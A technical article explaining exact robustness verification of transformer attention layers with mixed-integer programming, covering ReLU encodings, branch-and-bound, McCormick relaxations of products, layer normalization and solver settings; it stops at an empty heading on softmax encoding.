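# Exact Robustness Verification of Attention Networks with Mixed-Integer Programming

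## Attention layers, robustness queries and how exact verification works for ReLU networks

Robustness verification means proving or disproving that a trained neural network gives the same answer when its input changes slightly. Interest grew with the discovery of adversarial examples, inputs that are almost identical to an ordinary image or sentence but are classified differently, often with high confidence. Testing can find such inputs but can't rule them out, because even a small neighborhood of one image contains far more inputs than anyone could try. A verifier analyzes the whole neighborhood at once, and an exact verifier returns either a proof that no input in it changes the answer or a concrete input that does.

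One established way to build an exact verifier is to write the network as a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be integers, and solve it with a general-purpose solver. The approach dates from 2017 and suits networks whose only nonlinear parts are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output the larger of their input and zero. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models and many vision systems, also contain attention layers, which multiply variables together and normalize exponentials. Linear constraints cannot express either operation exactly, so verifying a transformer exactly requires extending the ReLU method or replacing parts of the model.

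### The robustness query

Take a classifier $f$ that maps an input $x$ to one score per class, $f_1(x), \dots, f_C(x)$, and answers with the class of the highest score. Let $x_0$ be a given input, $c$ the model's answer for it, and $\varepsilon$ a radius. The neighborhood is a norm ball:

$$B_p(x_0,\varepsilon)=\{x : \|x-x_0\|_p\le\varepsilon\}.$$

With $p=\infty$, the most common choice, each coordinate can change by up to $\varepsilon$ independently of the others. With $p=1$, $\varepsilon$ limits the sum of the absolute changes, and with $p=2$ it limits the Euclidean length of the change vector.

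A robustness query asks whether any input in this ball changes the model's answer. For each rival class $k$ the margin is $f_c(x)-f_k(x)$, and the answer stays $c$ as long as every margin is positive. The query therefore comes down to the sign of one number:

$$\gamma^*=\min_{x\in B_p(x_0,\varepsilon)}\ \min_{k\neq c}\ \bigl(f_c(x)-f_k(x)\bigr).$$

If $\gamma^*>0$, the model is robust on the ball. If $\gamma^*<0$, the input that attains the minimum is a counterexample. If $\gamma^*=0$, two classes tie, and the verdict depends on how the model breaks ties. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) showed in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that any logical combination of linear inequalities on a network's output can be reduced to this form by appending a few layers to the network. A solver that can find the sign of a minimum can therefore verify many properties besides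 robustness.

Many classifiers end with a softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities by dividing each score's exponential by the sum of all the exponentials. A verifier can usually ignore this step because it preserves the order of the scores. For example, scores of −1, 2 and 3 become probabilities of about 0.013, 0.265 and 0.721, so the third class has both the highest score and the highest probability. *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess, 2017) therefore drops the output softmax from its encoding. It also handles confidence ratios without the softmax, since one class is at least $\alpha$ times as probable as another exactly when its score is higher by at least $\ln\alpha$. A softmax inside an attention layer can't be dropped this way, because later layers use its actual values and not just their order.

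The second form of the question leaves the radius open and asks for the minimum adversarial perturbation, also called the robustness value:

$$r^*=\min_{x}\ \|x-x_0\|_p\quad\text{subject to}\quad \arg\max_i f_i(x)\neq c.$$

The answer to the yes-or-no query is "robust" at every radius below $r^*$ and "not robust" at every radius above it. A verifier that handles only fixed radii can therefore find $r^*$ by bisection, and ten queries narrow an interval of length 1 to less than 0.001. Some authors compare the model's answer on perturbed inputs with the true label instead of with its answer on $x_0$. The two conventions differ only when the model misclassifies $x_0$.

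### Sound, complete and exact

A verifier is sound if it never declares a non-robust model robust. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every query with a proof or a counterexample. Exact verification is both sound and complete for the model as encoded, but the encoding usually assumes real-number arithmetic, so these guarantees may not hold for the deployed network, which rounds. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), a study of verification for deployed networks, describes the mixed-integer tools it covers as "claimed to be sound and complete".

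Incomplete verifiers are faster because they solve an easier problem. They compute a set that contains every output the network can reach on the ball, plus some it cannot, and minimize the margin over this set. This gives a lower bound $L\le\gamma^*$. When $L$ is positive, so is $\gamma^*$, and the certificate is valid. When $L$ is negative, $\gamma^*$ may have either sign, because the worst point in the set may be one that no input in the ball produces. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) calls such cases false alarms with spurious counterexamples. A failure to certify therefore does not by itself show that the model is fragile, since the bound may be too loose.

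Lower bounds from incomplete verifiers can be far below the true minimum perturbation. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, computed true minimum perturbations for small classifiers of handwritten digits and compared them with the lower bounds from several incomplete verifiers. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the best certified bound was less than half the true value. At that ratio, a network robust to changes of 0.1 would be certified only for changes of less than 0.05. Ranking two networks by their certificates might therefore reflect how well each suits the verifier rather than how robust it is.

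Attacks err in the other direction. An attack searches for a counterexample, for instance by following gradients. Finding one settles the query, but failing to find one leaves it open. Complete verifiers can also leave a query open when they reach a time limit, and in practice they are always run with one. Giving a complete verifier more time can still settle more queries, whereas an incomplete method without refinement returns the same bound however long it runs.

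Verification tools therefore report one of three outcomes: the property holds, it is violated, or the result is unknown. In the 2026 edition of the field's annual competition, a correct proof or a valid counterexample earned 10 points, "unknown" earned nothing, and an incorrect result lost 150 points (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

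### One attention head and the block around it

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer. Its input is a sequence of $N$ tokens, which may stand for word pieces, image patches or time steps, each in the form of a vector $z_i$ of $D$ numbers. An attention head has three weight matrices, which training sets and which stay fixed during verification. It first computes a query, a key and a value for every token, each of dimension $D_H$:

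$$q_i=z_iW^Q,\qquad k_i=z_iW^K,\qquad v_i=z_iW^V.$$

The attention score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is the scaled dot product of the query of $i$ and the key of $j$:

$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{D_H}}.$$

Softmax turns the scores of token $i$ into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one, and the head's output for that token is the weighted sum of the values:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{N}e^{s_{il}}},\qquad o_i=\sum_{j=1}^{N}a_{ij}v_j.$$

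For example, if two tokens have scores of 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.73 and 0.27, and the output is 0.73 times the first value vector plus 0.27 times the second. Dividing by $\sqrt{D_H}$ keeps the scores moderate. If the components of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $D_H$. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large dot products push softmax into regions where its gradient is almost zero.

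An ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by fixed coefficients, whereas an attention head computes its coefficients from the input, so perturbing the input changes the queries, keys and values together. A verifier therefore has to handle scores that are products of variables, attention weights that contain exponentials of those products, and an output that multiplies those weights by the values, which also vary.

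A layer runs several heads in parallel, concatenates their outputs and applies one more weight matrix. The original model used eight heads of dimension 64 on token vectors of dimension 512. Around this multi-head attention (MSA) sits a block with a second, simpler stage. In the arrangement that Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers More Robust?*, verify, the block computes

$$u=z+\mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z)),\qquad z'=u+\mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(u)).$$

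The additions of $z$ and $u$ are residual connections, which a linear program can encode directly. LN is layer normalization. For a token vector $v$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it returns $w_i(v_i-\mu)/\sigma+b_i$ in coordinate $i$, where $w_i$ and $b_i$ are learned. Both $\mu$ and $\sigma$ depend on the input, so this step divides by a variable. Vaswani and colleagues normalized after each addition instead of before each stage.

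The second stage, the MLP, treats every token separately and computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(vW_1+b_1)W_2+b_2$. In the original model the inner layer had 2,048 ReLUs per token. Many later transformers instead use the GELU, which multiplies its input by the standard normal distribution function evaluated at that input. The GELU is smooth and has none of the exactly linear pieces that make up a ReLU. After the last block, the classifier of Liao and colleagues normalizes the token vectors once more, averages them and computes the class scores with a linear map.

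### One ReLU as a mixed-integer program

A linear program minimizes a linear function of real variables under linear constraints, and solvers routinely handle very large ones. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) also restricts some of the variables to integers, here to 0 or 1. A mixed-integer quadratically constrained program (MIQCP) also allows products of two variables in the constraints, and a mixed-integer nonlinear program (MINLP) allows functions such as the exponential. Justin, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-Integer Optimization for Responsible Machine Learning*, give the rule of thumb that MILPs are generally much easier to solve than MIQCPs or MINLPs with current technology.

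Consider a single ReLU, $y=\max(x,0)$, whose input lies between −1 and 2. Its graph has a bend at zero, and linear constraints alone cannot describe a bent line. A binary variable $a$ can record which side of the bend applies. For general bounds $l\le x\le u$ with $l<0<u$, Tjeng and colleagues use the four constraints

$$y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge x,\qquad y\le u\,a,\qquad y\le x-l(1-a).$$

The last two are big-M constraints. The binary variable switches each one on or off using a constant, here $u$ or $-l$, large enough that the constraint has no effect when it is off. The following example uses $l=-1$ and $u=2$.

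| Constraint | If $a=0$ | If $a=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $y\ge 0$ | $y\ge 0$ | $y\ge 0$ |
| $y\ge x$ | $y\ge x$ | $y\ge x$ |
| $y\le 2a$ | $y\le 0$ | $y\le 2$ |
| $y\le x+1-a$ | $y\le x+1$ | $y\le x$ |
| All four together | $y=0$ and $-1\le x\le 0$ | $y=x$ and $0\le x\le 2$ |

Both columns together give exactly the graph of the ReLU. The requirement that $a$ be 0 or 1 makes the problem hard, so a solver first lets $a$ take any value from 0 to 1. This easier problem is called a relaxation. Its feasible set contains the true one, so its optimum bounds the true optimum. At $x=0$ the upper constraints are $y\le 2a$ and $y\le 1-a$, which meet at $a=1/3$, so the relaxation allows $y$ to be as large as $2/3$ where the real unit outputs 0. Over the whole range, the upper bound on $y$ is the line $y=2(x+1)/3$, and the feasible region is a triangle with corners $(-1,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(2,2)$. Fixing $a$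 at either 0 or 1 removes the slack, and the only feasible output at $x=0$ is then 0.

For one unit with one input, this triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the graph, so no other linear constraints could shrink it. Real units take a weighted sum of many inputs, and for these the big-M constraints are looser than necessary. In *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, Anderson, Huchette and colleagues give the example of a ReLU applied to $x_1+x_2-1.5$, with both inputs between 0 and 1. At the point $(1,0)$ the sum is −0.5, so the output must be 0. The big-M relaxation allows 0.25, while the tightest convex relaxation allows only 0. Their formulation closes this gap and still uses only one binary variable. The number of inequalities grows exponentially with the number of inputs, but a solver can quickly find the violated ones and add only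 those.

### Branch-and-bound

Slack in one unit matters when it changes the verdict on the whole network. Suppose a tiny network has one input $x$ between −1 and 2, two ReLUs $y=\max(x,0)$ and $w=\max(-x,0)$, and the margin

$$m=\tfrac12+x-y+w.$$

Since $y-w=x$ for every $x$, the true margin is $1/2$ everywhere and the network is robust. The relaxation does not enforce this equality. At $x=0$ it permits $y=2/3$ together with $w=0$, so its minimum is $1/2-2/3=-1/6$. An incomplete verifier based on this relaxation would return "unknown".

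Branch-and-bound then splits on the binary variable $a$ for $y$. If $a=0$, the constraints force $y=0$ and $x\le 0$, and since $w\ge -x$, the margin is at least $1/2+x-x=1/2$. If $a=1$, they force $y=x$, and since $w\ge 0$, the margin is again at least $1/2$. Both lower bounds are positive and the two cases cover every input, so the proof is complete.

The general procedure described by Bunel and colleagues keeps a list of open subproblems and two bounds on the minimum margin. The lower bound is the smallest relaxation bound among the open subproblems, and the upper bound is the smallest margin found at an actual input. The solver picks a subproblem, splits it, bounds the parts, and discards any part whose lower bound exceeds the overall upper bound, because the minimum cannot lie there. For a yes-or-no query, it can start with the upper bound at zero and discard every part with a positive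 lower bound, without computing $\gamma^*$. The verifier *E-Globe* (2026) applies the same stopping rule to both bounds. A negative upper bound yields a counterexample and ends the search, and a positive lower bound on the minimum certifies robustness.

A solver could also split the input range, cutting $[-1,2]$ at zero in the example. This works badly for images with hundreds of coordinates. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) cites earlier work showing that splitting ReLUs into their two phases is far more efficient.

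In the toy network, the search never branched on the binary of $w$. That unit has a positive coefficient in the margin, so minimization lowers it to the larger of its two lower bounds, which is the exact ReLU output even without a binary. Xu, Zhang and Du (2026) built a theory around this effect in *SART*. They claim that an encoding can halve the number of binaries in a network's final layer, and they prove, under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, that the intermediate layers still need one binary per undecided unit. Their verifier treats each intermediate layer in turn as a temporary final layer, so the saving is available throughout the network.

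### Tight bounds and a finite search

The constants $l$ and $u$ must be supplied, and the running time depends heavily on how tight they are. An encoding that used −10 and 10 in place of −1 and 2 would still be correct, but its relaxation would allow $y=5$ at $x=0$. Loose constants weaken the bounds, which leads to more splitting. Justin and colleagues note that the strength of the relaxation often predicts the difficulty of a mixed-integer problem better than the number of variables or constraints does.

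Good bounds can also remove binary variables. A ReLU whose input is proven to stay between 0.3 and 1.1 is the identity on that range, and one whose input is proven to stay between −2 and −0.1 always outputs zero. Such units are called stable, and a single linear equation describes each one. Only an unstable unit, whose input may have either sign, needs a binary variable.

Interval arithmetic requires the least computation to find bounds. It passes the ranges of the inputs through the network one layer at a time. For example, if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are between 0 and 1, then $x_1-2x_2$ is between −2 and 1. The method treats the inputs of each layer as if they could vary independently, so its intervals tend to become too wide in deeper layers. Solving a linear program for each unit gives tighter bounds but takes more computation. Tjeng and colleagues use interval arithmetic first, then solve linear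 programs only for the units whose sign is still undecided.

Several groups developed mixed-integer encodings of ReLU networks within a few months in 2017. Cheng and colleagues used one to compute the smallest total perturbation that can change the prediction from a given class, over all inputs that the network assigns to that class with a given confidence. Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, proved that a network can produce a given output exactly when the corresponding program has a solution, and checked a small controller that balances a pole on a cart. Both encodings bounded each unit with one symmetric constant, in effect using $-M$ and $M$. Tjeng and colleagues used separate lower and upper bounds, computed only for the neighborhood in question. When they used symmetric constants in their own verifier instead,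 the mean time per image rose from 3.5 seconds to about 4,600 seconds.

Their best-known result is the exact worst-case error rate of a robustly trained convolutional classifier of handwritten digits when each pixel can change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Earlier work had only bounded this rate between 4.11%, from a strong gradient attack, and 5.82%, from the best certificates. Exact verification found a counterexample for 4.38% of the test images and proved that the network was robust on the rest. The 4.38% includes the 1.89% of images that the network misclassified without any perturbation.

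The same experiment shows why the method is practical. The network has 4,804 ReLUs, but on average only about 121 were possibly unstable within the neighborhood of a test image. Although 121 binary variables allow more than $10^{36}$ combinations, the solver explored fewer than two nodes of the search tree per image on average. Training made much of the difference. A network with the same architecture, trained by a different robust method, had about 546 possibly unstable units and took roughly 136 seconds per image. In the worst case, the time still grows exponentially with the number of unstable units, as expected for an NP-complete problem. Specialized solvers are now used alongside general mixed-integer ones. The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, combines branch-and-bound with fast linear bounds computed on graphics processors, and still uses the mixed-integer formulation for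 smaller networks.

The search can be slow, but it must end because a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Finitely many polyhedra cover the input set, and the network is a linear function on each of them. With $k$ unstable units, there are at most $2^k$ ways to fix all the binaries, and each gives a linear program that represents the network exactly. The same method handles a transformer's ReLU layers, but its softmax attention layers are not piecewise linear. Even after the solver has fixed the phase of every ReLU, the attention scores are still products of variables and the attention weights are still ratios of exponentials, so the remaining problem is not a linear program.

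## Products and quotients of variables: attention scores, value mixing and layer normalization

An attention block contains two products of variables, queries times keys for the scores and attention weights times values for the output. The layer normalization before the block also divides by a standard deviation that depends on the input. In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) presented what they believed to be the first verifier for transformers and listed these operations on two perturbed quantities among the main obstacles to verification.

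An MIQCP, whose constraints may contain products of variables, can express attention scores, value mixing and layer normalization exactly. Quotients can be rewritten as products, since $z=x/y$ is equivalent to $zy=x$ for $y>0$. The difficulty is that the solver's bounds on products may be loose when it relaxes these constraints. Softmax also contains a quotient, but an MIQCP cannot express its exponentials exactly.

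### When both factors vary

Written out by coordinates, the score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is

$$s_{ij}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{D_H}}\sum_{d=1}^{D_H}q_{id}\,k_{jd}.$$

Here $q_{id}$ depends only on token $i$, and $k_{jd}$ only on token $j$. If the perturbation can change both tokens, each of the $D_H$ terms is a product of two variables. If it can change only token $j$, the query coordinates are constants and the score is linear in the key. Likewise, if it can change only token $i$, the score is linear in the query. If neither token can change, the score is a constant. A perturbed token's score with itself always contains products of variables, because its query and key both vary.

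In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) attributes the computational hardness of verifying an attention head to the product of a varying query with the keys, not to softmax.

In value mixing, coordinate $d$ of the output for token $i$ is $\sum_j a_{ij}v_{jd}$. Changing a single token changes its key, which changes one score in every row, and normalization spreads that change to all the weights in the row. All the weights therefore vary, but the value $v_j$ varies only if token $j$ is perturbed. Fixing the query removes the products of variables from the scores, but the products $a_{ij}v_{jd}$ remain for each perturbed token $j$.

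If every token can change, the scores of one head require $N^2D_H$ products of variables, $D_H$ for each of the $N^2$ pairs of tokens. The head's output has $N\cdot D_H$ coordinates, each a sum of $N$ products, which adds another $N^2D_H$. The small transformer that Liao and colleagues verified has 10 tokens and two heads of dimension 4, which gives $2\times 2\times 10^2\times 4=1{,}600$ products in total.

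If only $t$ of the $N$ tokens can change, the scores in the first layer contain $t^2D_H$ products and value mixing contains $NtD_H$. With one perturbed token, the example has 4 products in the scores and 40 in the mixing per head, or 88 for both heads. Liao and colleagues perturbed only the last of the ten tokens, and their program still had about 700 quadratic constraints. That number is not directly comparable with 88, because one quadratic constraint can contain many products and their encoding of the normalization step uses additional products to sort the scores.

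| Tokens | Products, all tokens perturbed | Products, one token perturbed | ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,600 | 88 | 80 |
| 20 | 6,400 | 168 | 160 |
| 50 | 40,000 | 408 | 400 |
| 100 | 160,000 | 808 | 800 |

The table extends the same one-layer model, with eight ReLUs per token, to longer sequences. Doubling the length doubles the number of ReLUs but quadruples the number of products when every token can change. If just one token is perturbed, the number of products grows linearly, but only in the first attention layer. Every token's output from that layer depends on the perturbed token, so a second layer would have the full 1,600 products at 10 tokens.

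Causal language models are a partial exception because each position attends only to itself and to earlier positions. This leaves $N(N+1)/2$ pairs instead of $N^2$, and perturbing a token never affects the positions before it. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads of dimension 64, so a 10-token input still gives about a million products if all the tokens can change, and a 100-token input gives about 93 million.

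The number of products also depends on the encoding, and it is better to keep the queries and keys as separate variables. Since they are linear in the tokens, one could instead substitute the token coordinates directly into the score. For GPT-2 small, with 768 coordinates per token, this would increase the number of products per pair from 64 to as many as 589,824.

### The McCormick envelope

To relax a product $w=qk$, a solver needs bounds $l_q\le q\le u_q$ and $l_k\le k\le u_k$. Since $q-l_q$ and $k-l_k$ are both nonnegative, so is their product. Expanding $(q-l_q)(k-l_k)\ge 0$ gives a lower bound on $qk$ that is linear in $q$ and $k$. The other three ways of pairing a bound on $q$ with a bound on $k$ give three more inequalities:

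$$\begin{aligned}
w&\ge l_q k+l_k q-l_q l_k, & w&\ge u_q k+u_k q-u_q u_k,\\
w&\le u_q k+l_k q-u_q l_k, & w&\le l_q k+u_k q-l_q u_k.
\end{aligned}$$

These four inequalities form the McCormick envelope, which dates from 1976. They describe the smallest convex region that contains the graph of a single product over a box, as the triangle does for a ReLU. According to *Enhancing Quadratic Programming Solvers via Quadratic Nonconvex Reformulation* (2025), the solvers Gurobi and SCIP typically use the envelope to relax nonconvex quadratic problems.

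That region can still be large. If $q$ and $k$ both lie between −1 and 1, the inequalities become

$$w\ge -q-k-1,\qquad w\ge q+k-1,\qquad w\le k-q+1,\qquad w\le q-k+1.$$

At $q=k=0$ the true product is 0, but the relaxation allows any $w$ from −1 to 1. Interval arithmetic gives the same range, so the envelope is no tighter there.

The general error has a simple formula. Let $\Delta_q=u_q-l_q$ and $\Delta_k=u_k-l_k$ be the widths of the two ranges, and describe a point by its relative position, $q=l_q+\alpha\Delta_q$ and $k=l_k+\beta\Delta_k$, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ between 0 and 1. The two upper bounds exceed the true product by

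$$(1-\alpha)\beta\,\Delta_q\Delta_k\qquad\text{and}\qquad \alpha(1-\beta)\,\Delta_q\Delta_k.$$

Only the smaller excess matters. It is at most the geometric mean of the two, $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\beta(1-\beta)}\;\Delta_q\Delta_k$, and since $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ never exceeds $1/4$, this is at most $\Delta_q\Delta_k/4$. The center of the box attains this value. The same argument works for the lower bounds, so the largest error in either direction is

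$$\frac{\Delta_q\,\Delta_k}{4}.$$

For ranges of width 2 this gives 1, as in the example. The error is zero on the edges of the box because one of the factors equals one of its bounds there. The relaxation of a product with a binary variable is therefore exact once the solver fixes the binary at 0 or 1.

Shi and colleagues derived similar bounds for a method that passes one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound through the network. They therefore looked for the single plane on each side that leaves the least volume between itself and the product. The best planes are McCormick inequalities, and the two on each side leave the same volume. Keeping only one plane per side raises the largest error from $\Delta_q\Delta_k/4$ to $\Delta_q\Delta_k$ and triples the average error over the box. A mixed-integer solver can keep all four inequalities.

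Errors in the individual products add up in the attention score. With $D_H=4$ and all query and key coordinates between −1 and 1, each of the four products can be off by up to 1. After division by $\sqrt 4$, the score could be anywhere from −2 to 2 at a point where the true score is 0. If two tokens both have scores in that range, softmax could give the first a weight anywhere between 0.018 and 0.982. These errors shrink quickly as the perturbation radius decreases. In the first layer, the widths of the query and key ranges are roughly proportional to the radius, so halving it cuts the error in each product to about a quarter.

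In value mixing, the solver can also use the constraint that the weights sum to one. For example, with ten weights between 0 and 1 and ten values between −1 and 1, all ten products could equal 1 without this constraint, giving an output of 10. The McCormick inequality $w_j\le a_j$ bounds each product $w_j$ by its weight $a_j$. Adding the ten inequalities shows that the output is at most the sum of the weights, which the constraint fixes at 1.

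Relaxing the products one at a time also loses the connections between them. Suppose two tokens always have the same key $k$, so their products with a query $q$ are equal. The envelopes treat the products separately, so at $q=k=0$ they allow one to be 1 and the other −1. The difference is then 2 instead of 0, and softmax depends only on differences between scores. In this case an encoding could avoid the error by multiplying the query by the difference of the two keys. Ataei proves more generally that when a relaxation treats one operation at a time, its error on second-order terms is the sum of the worst errors of the separate operations, even if no single input produces all of those errors together.

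### Spatial branching

Since the error depends on the widths, a solver can reduce it by splitting a range. Splitting $q\in[-1,1]$ at zero gives two boxes in which $q$ has width 1 and $k$ still has width 2, so the largest error falls from 1 to 0.5. The error disappears at the old worst point, $q=k=0$, because that point now lies on an edge of both boxes. The new worst points are $q=\pm 0.5$, $k=0$, where the true product is 0 and the relaxation allows values from −0.5 to 0.5.

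Spatial branching repeats this step inside a branch-and-bound search. The solver splits the range of a continuous variable, instead of fixing a binary one, and recomputes the McCormick inequalities for each part.

In a small example, the margin is $0.3+qk$, and the perturbation can reach any point with $|q|+|k|\le 1$. The smallest possible product is $-0.25$, at $(0.5,-0.5)$ and $(-0.5,0.5)$, so the true minimum margin is 0.05 and the model is robust.

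| Splits so far | Smallest relaxed margin |
|---|---|
| None | −0.70 |
| $q$ at 0 | −0.37 |
| $k$ at 0 as well | −0.20 |
| $q$ at ±0.5 as well | −0.03 |
| $k$ at ±0.5 as well | 0.05 |

After the third row, the solver can discard the two quadrants where $q$ and $k$ have the same sign, since the margin there is at least 0.3. It then splits only the other two quadrants and finishes with ten boxes. The last bound is exact because the worst inputs happen to lie at corners of boxes. In general, the bound only approaches the true minimum.

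A single split at zero removes the relaxation error of a ReLU, but a product of two variables is curved on every box of positive width, so no finite set of linear pieces can represent it exactly.

The search can still end after finitely many steps, because the answer to a yes-or-no query depends only on the sign of the minimum margin $\gamma^*$. If $\gamma^*$ is positive, every lower bound is positive once the boxes are small enough, because the rest of the network magnifies the products' errors by at most a bounded factor and the total error in each box falls below $\gamma^*$. Finitely many boxes of that size cover the bounded ranges. If $\gamma^*$ is negative, the relaxed solutions approach real inputs as the boxes shrink, and evaluating the network at those inputs eventually gives a counterexample. An idealized search can run forever only if $\gamma^*=0$.

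The amount of work therefore depends on how close the model is to changing its answer. If a margin contains a single product with coefficient 1, a true minimum of 0.05 guarantees a proof once $\Delta_q\Delta_k$ is below 0.2. For a minimum of 0.001, $\Delta_q\Delta_k$ may have to fall below 0.004, which takes ten halvings along the path to the critical box if both widths start at 2. With thousands of products, the solver cannot feasibly split everything this finely and relies on discarding most boxes early.

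The solver needs to split only one factor of each product, because the error $\Delta_q\Delta_k/4$ goes to zero if either width does. Each query coordinate appears in the products with all $N$ keys, so splitting its range tightens $N$ products. In the 10-token example, the 400 score products of a head involve only 40 query coordinates.

### Layer normalization

Implementations of layer normalization add a small constant $\epsilon_{\mathrm{LN}}$ to the variance so that the divisor cannot be zero. For a token with coordinates $x_1,\dots,x_D$ and mean $\mu$, quadratic constraints express the whole operation exactly:

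$$s^2=\frac1D\sum_{i=1}^{D}(x_i-\mu)^2+\epsilon_{\mathrm{LN}},\qquad s\ge 0,\qquad y_i\,s=x_i-\mu\quad (i=1,\dots,D).$$

The learned scale and shift then give the output $w_iy_i+b_i$, which is linear in $y_i$. Without the condition $s\ge 0$, the solver could choose the negative root and flip the sign of every $y_i$. The constraints contain $D$ squares for the variance, one for $s$ and $D$ products $y_is$, so each token adds $2D+1$ quadratic terms per normalization. The inputs of Liao and colleagues have 14 coordinates per token and their one-layer architecture normalizes three times, so full normalization of all ten tokens would need 870 quadratic terms.

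Loose bounds are a bigger obstacle than the number of terms. Shi and colleagues found that the bounds become loose when the variance may be small. If the range of $x_i-\mu$ includes zero, the lower bound on its square is zero. If this happens in many coordinates, the lower bound on the variance is also close to zero, and dividing by a number that might be tiny gives a huge upper bound.

Suppose, as is typical, that $\epsilon_{\mathrm{LN}}=10^{-5}$ and that every centered coordinate of a token with $D=14$ coordinates lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Then $s$ is known only to lie between 0.003 and 0.1, and interval division bounds $y_i$ only by about ±32. The McCormick error for $y_is$ can reach 1.5, although the product itself never exceeds 0.1 in absolute value, so the constraint has almost no effect on the relaxation. A normalized coordinate can never exceed $\sqrt{D-1}$ in absolute value, which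 is about 3.6 here. Adding this limit lowers the error to about 0.17, which is still more than the product's largest value. Reducing the error further requires splitting the range of $s$. Each split tightens all $D$ products of a token because they share the same $s$.

Part of the difficulty comes from layer normalization itself. A token with two coordinates has centered coordinates $t$ and $-t$, and its first output is $t/\sqrt{t^2+\epsilon_{\mathrm{LN}}}$. This is close to 1 for positive $t$ and −1 for negative $t$, with a slope of about 316 at zero. A perturbation that moves $t$ across zero therefore changes the output abruptly, however tight the relaxation is.

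Shi and colleagues avoided the division by changing the model. They left out the standard deviation and used

$$\mathrm{LN}_i(x)=w_i(x_i-\mu)+b_i.$$

This version is linear in the token, so a verifier can merge it into the weight matrix that follows without making the program harder to solve. Liao and colleagues adopted it for their exact verifier, partly to get tighter bounds on the variables.

Full layer normalization and the linearized version compute different functions. With $w_i=1$ and $b_i=0$, full normalization maps both $(1,2,3)$ and $(10,20,30)$ to about $(-1.22,0,1.22)$. The linearized version maps the first token to $(-1,0,1)$ and the second to $(-10,0,10)$, because it subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. Developers therefore have to train the model with the linearized version from the start, and a proof for that model does not apply to a network with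 the same weights and the division restored.

To measure the benefit, Shi and colleagues trained sentiment classifiers with each version and certified how far one word's embedding could move without changing the answer. For comparison, they tried every word in the vocabulary and recorded the distance to the nearest word that changed the answer. The average results for a one-layer model of Yelp reviews under the $\ell_2$ norm were as follows.

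| Layer normalization | Certified radius | Distance to nearest answer-changing word | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.019 | 15.4 | 0.13% |
| Linearized | 0.483 | 1.0 | 48% |
| None | 0.447 | 0.9 | 49% |

The raw distances are hard to compare across rows because full normalization cancels the scale of the embeddings, so a distance of 1 can mean different things in different models. The ratio is more informative. Removing the division raises it by a factor of several hundred, while accuracy changes by no more than one percentage point in any of the models compared. The ratio does not measure looseness alone, because the certificate must also exclude answer-changing points between words, and the nearest of these may be much closer than the nearest answer-changing word. The figures come from linear bounds without branching, so they do not show how an MIQCP solver would perform with full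 normalization.

Ataei leaves the model unchanged but, in the experiments on GPT-2 small, perturbs the normalized tokens that a head reads instead of the model's input. The division in layer normalization therefore happens before the part under analysis, and the certificate covers a neighborhood of normalized tokens, which differs from a neighborhood of the model's input.

### Nonconvex quadratic constraints in current solvers

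A quadratic constraint is convex if the points that satisfy it form a convex set, as $x^2+y^2\le 1$ does, and solvers can handle such constraints efficiently. The equation $w=qk$ describes a saddle-shaped surface, which is not convex. General solvers have accepted nonconvex quadratic constraints only fairly recently. Gurobi has supported them since version 9.0 and has enabled this support by default since version 11.0. Liao and colleagues used version 9.5, so they would have had to switch it on.

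Gurobi's NonConvex parameter controls how the solver handles nonconvex terms. According to the *NonConvex* page for version 11.0, setting 0 returns an error unless a linearization removes these terms, and setting 1 returns an error only if preprocessing cannot eliminate or linearize them. With setting 2, the solver translates the problem into bilinear form and applies spatial branching. The default is almost equivalent to setting 2, according to *Nonconvex Strategy*, a page in the documentation of AIMMS, a modeling system that can call Gurobi.

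In bilinear form, each product has its own variable and its own constraint $w=qk$. Slides from Gurobi (2020) show the four McCormick inequalities for this constraint and treat the square of a single variable $x$ as a special case. For a square, the solver can branch into $x\le 0$ and $x\ge 0$ and update the relaxation separately within each branch. Gurobi also describes its handling of nonconvex constraints as a dynamic outer approximation, in which linear inequalities enclose the feasible set.

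Verification requires a global lower bound on the margin, since a local optimum with a positive margin does not rule out a negative margin at another input. According to Gurobi's *Quadratic Constraints* page, other nonconvex solvers often find only locally optimal solutions, whereas Gurobi's algorithms explore the whole search space. They therefore provide a globally valid lower bound and, given enough time, a global optimum, subject to numerical tolerances.

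Specialized verifiers can also branch on products, as general solvers do. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, added splits of this type to one such verifier. Before verification starts, their method computes the split points that give the tightest linear bounds for many possible ranges and stores them in a table. During the search, the verifier looks up split points in this table instead of simply halving each range.

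## Encoding softmax: exponentials, line segments and nonlinear solvers

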